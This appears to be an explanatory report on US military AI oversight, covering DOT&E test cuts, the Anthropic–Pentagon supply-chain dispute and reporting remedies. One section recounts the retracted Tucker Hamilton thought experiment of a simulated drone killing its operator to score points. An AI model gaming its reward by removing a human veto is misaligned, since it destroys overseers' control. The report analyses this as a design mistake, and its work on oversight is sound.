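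To show that delay is the greater risk, Hegseth would need evidence of how soon an enemy will field a comparable system, how well it will work, how much the American system would change the outcome, and how long each check takes. His critics would need failure rates in realistic conditions, the harm a typical failure does, and how often operators catch a failure in time. They would also need to know whether a fault would appear in every copy at once, as a software fault can. Much of the evidence his critics need can come only from the tests that would be shortened to reduce delay.

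The memo contains neither set of figures, though a classified annex on some special projects may hold more. In public, Hegseth ordered measures of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and its "mission impact". Mission impact is a kind of performance, so Inkstick, an online security magazine, went a little too far in complaining that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by "reliability or performance". But Hegseth did not ask for failure rates, and GAO's survey had already shown that some projects might go unmonitored after deployment. The Pentagon could therefore learn how fast it was adopting AI without learning whether the risk was worth it.

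Claiming to be ahead already weakens the case for haste, since the side that is ahead risks less by testing for another month. But war is a reason to hurry, and by spring the United States was fighting Iran. Officials told ABC News that the Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East. In terms of the truck example, the chance of war had become 100 per cent. The mine-resistant trucks sent to Iraq are a precedent for moving quickly in wartime, though only with proven technology.

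Suppliers have an obvious interest in the argument, since a company with a product ready will rarely object to fewer checks. NPR reports that Hegseth also made the argument in a January speech at SpaceX, where he complained of committee cycles lasting "months and years". By May, SpaceX was one of seven companies with new Pentagon agreements on AI, though nothing suggests that the speech led to the deal.

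### The drone that attacked its operator

The most famous false alarm about military AI came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in May 2023. According to Verdict, he said of a drone, "We were training it in simulation" to find and attack surface-to-air missiles. The drone earned points for destroying the missiles, but a human operator sometimes told it not to, and Hamilton said it responded by killing the operator.

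The society's report of the summit included the story, and a screenshot of that report spread on Twitter, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton had admitted he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone quotes him as adding that the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and would not need to in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

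So no drone, real or simulated, had done any of this. The story's reasoning still holds under certain assumptions. If a drone scores ten points for each missile site and the operator forbids attacks on three sites out of ten, an obedient drone scores 70, while one that first removes the operator scores 100. Software that searches for the highest score could find the second strategy if the designers had made it possible in the simulation and set no penalty for it.

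The outcome also depends on what the drone does when it receives no reply. If it may fire unless the operator objects, removing the operator removes the veto, but if each attack requires approval, the drone can earn no more points without the operator. Hamilton described the operator saying both yes and no, so his account doesn't establish which rule applied. The thought experiment illustrates a design mistake to avoid, but it provides no evidence of how often that mistake occurs in real systems.

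The story spread because it was vivid, it came from the officer in charge of testing AI, and, as The War Zone noted, concern about the technology was surging. The denial then spread because the story was already widely known, and because it was short, official, and appealing to people who already thought such fears were hype.

The Air Force's denial is probably true, although it had an interest in denying the story and its first explanation was poor. A spokesperson said that Hamilton's remarks had been "taken out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*, but no context changes the meaning of "We were training it in simulation". Hamilton's own explanation, that he misspoke, fits his words better. An officer might retract a true story under pressure, but finding such a fault in a simulation would have been ordinary and harmless, so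 there would have been little reason to hide it.

Hamilton's mistake made the Air Force's technology look worse, and a correction followed in under two weeks. The Army took more than a year to lower its claims for the Patriot missile. The Patriot's record was much harder to check than a single anecdote, but the Air Force also wanted the 2023 correction.

### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 a supplier's warning about its own product led to a long dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon had always barred using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit every lawful use. The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

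On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of certain government contracts. Yet the Pentagon had said that it did not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

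The Pentagon's public justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model could contain "backdoors". In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. By then the government had backed away from the claim, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

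On this point the Pentagon overstated a danger, and the timing suggests that its interests played a part. Claude and the two restrictions stayed the same while the official view of them changed. The Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and it identified no supply-chain risk until 2 March. On 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened either to exclude the company as a risk or to force it to supply the model as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here."

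The government's remaining argument was about trust. Its lawyer told an appeal hearing in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A buyer can reasonably trust a supplier less after a bitter quarrel, even if the product is the same. That loss of trust is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is weaker evidence of a threat to national security.

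### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two separate laws, and each led to its own court case:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Can an openly stated restriction make a supplier a risk? | No, the law concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Yes, bad intent is not necessary |
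| Did the government violate free speech? | Yes, it retaliated against criticism | No |

Differences in the laws' wording explain part of the conflict, because only section 3252 defines the risk in terms of an "adversary". The appeals court read "manipulate" in the other law to cover skilful control without a bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the majority as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable for military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement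 of restrictions". The two courts also disagree directly on free speech.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree. For now, both rulings stand.

### Reporting a limit or imposing a policy

On one reading, Anthropic acted as a careful supplier should by telling its customer what the product could not safely do. In emails to the Pentagon quoted by Lin, Amodei attributed the proposed limits to the company's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million and much other business, which is a reason to doubt that it refused for publicity.

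On the other reading, Anthropic was trying to decide how the military may fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Some of Anthropic's statements support him. The company said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". More reliable systems would not answer his objection to surveillance. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

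Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly because of its values and to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability, so both readings are partly right. But Anthropic insisted on a contractual ban as well as a warning about reliability, and a ban, unlike a warning, takes the decision away from the buyer. The Pentagon could have accepted the warning, rejected the ban, and relied on its own rules for testing autonomous weapons. Neither side gave outsiders much to check. Amodei's statement contains no failure rate for Claude in a weapon, and Michael's memo does not explain how a backdoor would work.

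A supplier reading Michael's memo cannot tell whether it is safe to question its own technology's ability to do a job. At the February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and the designation followed only when the company refused his terms. Other suppliers could conclude that it is safe to report a limit privately as long as the customer keeps the final say. But in the memo, Michael counted it against Anthropic that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to another contractor. Lin noted that the record does not show whether the executive doubted the operation's morality or Claude's ability to do the job.

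The Pentagon will also find its other suppliers' silence harder to interpret. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Suppose ten companies sell AI to the military and five know of a serious limit in their product. If four of the five report it, six companies are silent and only one of them (17 per cent) is hiding a limit. If fear of exclusion leaves only one willing to report, nine are silent and four of them (44 per cent) are hiding a limit. The Pentagon could reduce that fear by requiring every supplier to disclose known limits and promising never to exclude a supplier solely for disclosing them.

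## Whether independent testers, auditors and leaks correct the record

A promise not to punish suppliers for disclosing a limit would bring more limits to light, but someone independent still has to look for the faults that nobody knows about or admits. In the United States several bodies do this work, with different access to the evidence:

| Who checks | What they can see | Whom they answer to | Speed | Example |
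|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service test agency | Its own trials | Head of the service | Before full production | Gave up on a reliability test of the Sergeant York, though the Army kept buying the gun |
| DOT&E | Test records of the programmes it oversees | Defence secretary and Congress | Before full production, and yearly | Supplied evidence that helped to end the Sergeant York |
| GAO | Records that the Pentagon hands over | Congress | Months to years | Showed how weak the Army's evidence was for the Patriot's success rate |
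| Accident investigators | Wreckage, recordings and witnesses from one event | The service | Weeks to months | Corrected the account of Iran Air 655 in under seven weeks |
| Reporters | Whatever their sources pass on | Editors and readers | Days to months | Revealed the 2025 drone-boat collision |

Of these, only DOT&E both sees test data as they come in and is outside the service that wants the weapon. Auditors and reporters depend mostly on records that others made, so a change in DOT&E's size affects what they can find out.

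### The 2025 cuts to DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed seven days to notify the civilians losing their jobs and to end all contractor support. He also put the office's senior executives on leave and made Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, its acting director.

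Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. DOT&E did have duties beyond those in its founding laws. Its report for fiscal year 2025 listed six activities assigned by a Pentagon directive, including one that develops tools for planning strikes. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, called the office valuable but burdensome and said that its scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

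Redundancy does not easily explain a cut this large. DOT&E went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, a fall of 76 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time. In Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), a defence official gave a lower starting figure of 94 staff, including 82 civilians, which made the cut look closer to half. The official may have left out civilians on loan from the services, whom Hegseth's memo returned to their services.

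Albon (2025) reported another possible motive in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*. Unnamed sources said Hegseth had acted at least partly because DOT&E planned to oversee testing of the Golden Dome missile shield. His memo does not mention the shield, so this remains an allegation. The Pentagon could answer it by releasing the internal review, but as of August 2026 it had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts, according to Senator Warren's office.

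In June 2026 GAO reported that the office's remaining action officers, who assess individual weapons, had since taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor managing it had stopped work. They also had less secure space for classified work. Scanlon adds that the office was short of expertise in electronic warfare and had lost its senior deputy directors, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general. Lower-ranking staff took over the deputies' duties on top of their own.

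GAO also credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes, and it confirmed no case of troops receiving a weapon with a fault that the smaller office had missed. Such a case would be hard to find, because a missed fault may never be documented. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts. Its workload had risen from about two programmes per post (265 programmes and 126 posts) to nearly four (173 programmes and 45 posts). The real increase was probably larger, because DOT&E also lost most of its contract staff, at least for a time.

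Whether $300 million a year is a good saving depends on what a larger office would have prevented. Cancelling the Navy's minehunter saved an estimated $750 million, so a larger office would cover its extra cost if it led to one more cancellation of that size every two and a half years, but nobody has shown that it would.

Congress has resisted the cuts, but its measures have been weak. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to fulfil its legal duties, but the Pentagon decides how much is enough. Responsible Statecraft reports a proposal to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. A statement attached to a 2026 spending law also gave DOT&E 60 days to report how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May.

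### How many programmes left the list

Published figures for the shortened oversight list conflict because they come from different dates and count different things:

| Date | Programmes | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | 265 | The whole list |
| May 2025 | 251 | Operational testing |
| 7 August 2025 | 152 | Operational testing |
| 30 September 2025 | 173 | Operational testing, live-fire testing or both |

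GAO gives the number of programmes under DOT&E oversight as 265 before the cuts and 173 after, a drop of 92, which some accounts give as "90". POGO gives 251 before and 152 after, a drop of 99. The gap of 21 between 152 and 173 is probably programmes that DOT&E still oversaw for live-fire testing alone, since it said that it had dropped some programmes from one kind of oversight and not the other. Breaking Defense described 173 as the number before the cuts, but GAO's figures show that it was the number afterwards. A letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) gives the number removed as 94 in one place and 99 in another, without explaining the difference.

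The letter also raises a more serious question about what the Pentagon told Congress. On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Warren that the list held 251 programmes. Two days later DOT&E posted the shorter list, dated 31 July. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross suspected that the Pentagon had knowingly given an outdated number. Officials may have quoted the list that was public at the time because the new one was still awaiting release, but a candid answer would have mentioned that more than a third of the programmes were about to be removed.

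The number of programmes removed overstates the loss of oversight, because some had finished testing, merged with others or ended. Others still needed oversight, including the Army's planned long-range assault aircraft, which the Army was trying to speed up before its testing was complete.

### Whether testing delays weapons

Hegseth argues for a smaller office partly on the grounds that oversight delays weapons. In 2011, after officials who buy weapons made similar complaints, the Pentagon reviewed 40 programmes with significant delays. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reports that problems found in testing had delayed 37 of them, and that those problems caused much longer delays than the testing itself. The findings are more credible than a defence by the testers alone because Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's chief buyer, signed them together with DOT&E's director.

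DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) extended the analysis to 115 programmes that had slipped by about six months or more. Most had several causes of delay, so the figures add up to more than 115:

| Cause that contributed to the delay | Programmes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance problems found in testing | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
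| Problems in carrying out the tests | 26 | 23% |

Problems in carrying out the tests were never the only cause of a delay. Sixteen of the 26 cases were Navy programmes, where a ship or a target was often unavailable. DOT&E also found that delays were longer when problems emerged in operational rather than developmental testing, because engineers had settled the design by the operational stage. This is a reason to test earlier, but it gives little support for testing less.

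DOT&E was judging its own work, and Inside Defense expected the study to help the office's supporters in a coming fight in Congress over its independence. The study also measured delay against each programme's schedule, so it did not count testing time that was already planned. If a programme plans three years of development and one of testing, and finishes on time, testing still takes up a quarter of the wait. The study is good evidence that testing alone rarely puts programmes behind schedule, but not that a schedule with less testing would take just as long. With less testing, though, the troops might have received many of those 87 weapons with their problems unsolved.

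GAO, which had less at stake, reviewed ten of the most significant disputes over operational testing in 2015 and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in every one. But service officials told GAO that some of the tests DOT&E wanted went beyond what was necessary. Resolving the disputes over the F-35 fighter and a new version of a Navy destroyer involved hundreds of millions of dollars in additional costs.

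### What the checkers gain

POGO, which campaigns for more testing, described the same GAO review more favourably in *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, writing that GAO had looked for significant added cost and time and "found no such thing". That is hard to reconcile with added costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. Campaigners need a clear story to win support, reporters get more readers from a crash than from a safe landing, and opposition politicians gain from a scandal. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, predicted that the reduced office would "unquestionably fail".

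Critics accuse the testers of gaining money and influence by finding fault. If that strongly influenced DOT&E's decisions, the office would rarely approve anything. In fiscal year 2025 it approved 87 individual test plans and 28 broader testing strategies, and rejected one of each. It rated four of 11 systems effective, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. Even if the true rate had stayed at 53 per cent, four or fewer systems would be rated effective about one time in five, so the drop is weak evidence that DOT&E had become harsher. On survivability, six of 12 systems passed, or 50 per cent, up from 30 per cent before.

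Pass rates alone cannot show whether testers are biased, because nobody knows how many of the weapons should have passed. A favourable verdict that later events confirm is more useful. According to DOT&E, the 2002 operational test of an improved Patriot predicted its success against simple ballistic missiles in Iraq the following year, a success that the Defense Science Board largely confirmed. According to FlightGlobal, DOT&E also found that a new airborne jammer did as well as its predecessor, and sometimes better, but was "currently not suitable" for operations because of reliability concerns. A tester looking only for faults could have left out the favourable comparison.

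Another reported success is weaker evidence that DOT&E judges weapons fairly. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that DOT&E found the bombs "functioned as intended" and then removed the weapon from its list. That finding may be entirely correct. But DOT&E had just lost most of its posts, and it would have been risky to report that the bombs had failed in a famous strike, so it had a reason to praise them. Since the cuts, there may be as much danger of DOT&E being too lenient as too harsh.

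### What audits and leaks change

GAO can expose a problem but cannot order anyone to fix it. In December 2025 it made 13 recommendations on test policy after finding that the Pentagon did not consistently involve testers early or collect users' opinions as designs developed. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that the Pentagon accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected one, which called for building users' feedback into its test plans. According to Senator Warren's office, by August 2026 the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13, even those it had accepted. Eight months is, however, a short time to rewrite policy across several departments.

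Leaks can reach the public much faster, as they did after the drone-boat collision. But a leaked video of a crash does not show how many trips ended safely, and the person who leaks it, who may be a worried engineer or work for a rival supplier, chooses which crash the public sees. It is also hard to show that a leak changed a programme. While reporting on the collision, Reuters learned that the Pentagon had already paused a software contract, so its story cannot have caused the pause.

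Leaks are most useful when official records later confirm them, as happened with the Sergeant York. If DOT&E evaluates fewer weapons, reporters will have fewer such records.

### Two inquiries into one crash

After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force usually holds two inquiries with different purposes. One, run by a safety board, tries to prevent future accidents. The board can promise witnesses that the service will not use their statements to punish them, and it keeps those statements and its own conclusions confidential. This protection is called safety privilege. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release such witness statements.

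An accident investigation board then prepares a report for the public. It receives factual material from the safety board, such as flight recordings and maintenance records, but not the confidential statements or the analysis. It has to take its own testimony and cannot promise witnesses the same protection. The Army and Navy also separate safety inquiries from legal or administrative ones, although outsiders often have to request the results.

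Suppose a drone operator silenced an alarm that had sounded falsely all week, and then missed a real warning. The operator can admit this to the safety board, and the service can repair the alarm, but the operator may say as little as possible to the accident board. The accident board could then blame the operator in its public report for missing a warning, while the safety board blames the alarm in its confidential one, even though both boards worked honestly with the evidence they had.

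The service gains the candour that Sagan found lacking after nuclear near misses. But outsiders cannot see how often the two boards disagree or whether the service carried out the safety board's recommendations. A service that wants to protect a machine's reputation can also cite a public report that blames the crew and not mention the confidential findings.

### Failures of learned software

Safety privilege only partly suits the failures of learned software, which derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules that an engineer wrote. Confidential testimony remains valuable because the engineers who chose the examples and the soldiers who relied on the software have careers to protect. But much of the evidence is in recordings, and the privilege does not normally cover recorded facts. A public board could therefore describe those facts unless the service classifies them or the supplier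 claims a trade secret.

Investigators can use those recordings only if somebody keeps them. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts about what to record after an attack on an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps. They recommend keeping the record of messages and actions, the contents of the agent's memory, and the versions of its tools and other components. They note that the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. European Union law requires operators to keep certain logs for at least six months, which the researchers warn may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. They studied security failures in agents built on language models, so their list would need changes for drones, but drone investigators would need most of the same information.

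With the right records, investigators could rerun an autonomous system's decision, which they can't do with a human pilot's. If an unmanned truck hits a fallen tree, they could feed the same camera images to the same software, then darken the tree or raise the sun in those images to see when the truck would brake. They need the exact version that was running, so a supplier that updates its software every week could accidentally destroy the best evidence.

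The results also matter beyond the unit that had the crash, because every truck with the same software probably has the same weakness. A confidential report that stays within one service would leave other services and allies at risk of similar crashes. The services could keep testimony confidential and still share the technical cause with everyone who uses the software.

### What Congress learns about autonomous weapons

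Congress does not have to wait for an accident to ask about autonomous weapons. Three recent defence acts have added reporting duties under Directive 3000.09, as Basumallik and colleagues describe:

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024 | Any change to the directive, and the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed, including those with waivers | Yearly to the end of 2029 |
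| Fiscal year 2026 | Each waiver, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

All of this goes to the defence committees of Congress. A waiver notice must be unclassified, although the Pentagon may attach a classified annex. That makes publication possible, but the waiver law does not require it. The general duty to post reports to Congress online might cover the yearly report, subject to national security exceptions that may also protect DOT&E's withdrawn reports. It is less clear whether a waiver notice counts as a report. The public may therefore see none of this unless a committee releases it.

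The reporting duties also leave gaps in what Congress learns. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and that waivers from earlier years might not appear in the yearly reports. As described, the duties cover approvals, deployments and waivers but not failure rates, so a committee could learn that the Pentagon had deployed a munition without learning how often it attacks the wrong vehicle.

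The bill for fiscal year 2027 could change some of this. As of July 2026, the House draft required procedures for identifying the commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an autonomous system's use of force. The Senate draft set out a much more detailed policy but did not directly address waivers, so it was unclear whether they would still be allowed. The drafts also covered internal Pentagon reporting of AI incidents and weaknesses, which would help investigators but would not by itself inform the public.

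### Four remedies compared

Each of the usual proposals for more honest reporting changes a different incentive, and officials could find a way round each of them:

| Remedy | Incentive it changes | How officials could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent funding for tests | A programme no longer pays for trials that may embarrass it | Cut the testers' staff or the number of weapons they oversee |
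| Failure definitions fixed before tests | Nobody gains by reclassifying a failure after seeing the result | Write lenient definitions at the start |
| Mandatory incident reports | Hiding a failure becomes riskier than reporting it | Define "incident" narrowly or file false reports |
| Unclassified summaries | Secrecy no longer protects a bad result | Publish a summary too vague to check |

Defining a failure before the trial would cost the least. Suppose an unmanned boat must average 40 hours between failures, and it stops ten times in 200 hours. The crew quickly repairs three of the faults, operator error caused two, and five are breakdowns at sea. Counting all ten gives an average of 20 hours. Leaving out the quick repairs and the operator errors gives 40. Both exclusions are defensible, but if the programme office chooses them after the trial, it can keep excluding failures until the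 boat passes.

Each Pentagon programme's master test plan already sets out criteria for judging the system, and DOT&E must approve the plan for any programme it oversees. This was not enough in the case of the Navy's minehunter, because the flattering figures came from a contractor's trial with looser rules. Congress could require that any reliability figure it receives use the definitions for operational testing, or appear beside a figure that does.

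Independent funding for testing would remove a programme manager's reason to resist an extra month of trials. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports the general idea, since auditors there reported more truthfully once they had a financial reason to be accurate. But testers who spend someone else's money may ask for more trials than they need, as service officials complained to GAO. Congress would also need to protect staffing, since Hegseth cut DOT&E's posts and contractors as well as its budget. It might need to require a published reason whenever a programme leaves the oversight list.

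Requiring people to report incidents can add paperwork without making the record more accurate, as *Lying to Ourselves* found among overworked Army officers. Automatic recording would reduce the workload, and a version of safety privilege would make honest answers less risky for the people who give them. Incident reports matter most for software that changes after it is tested.

Unclassified summaries depend on the other remedies. If the Navy had published a summary of the minehunter's early trials using its own counting rules, more people would have seen the wrong number. A summary that also gave the definitions, the hours in the water and the failures excluded from the count would have let readers recalculate the number.
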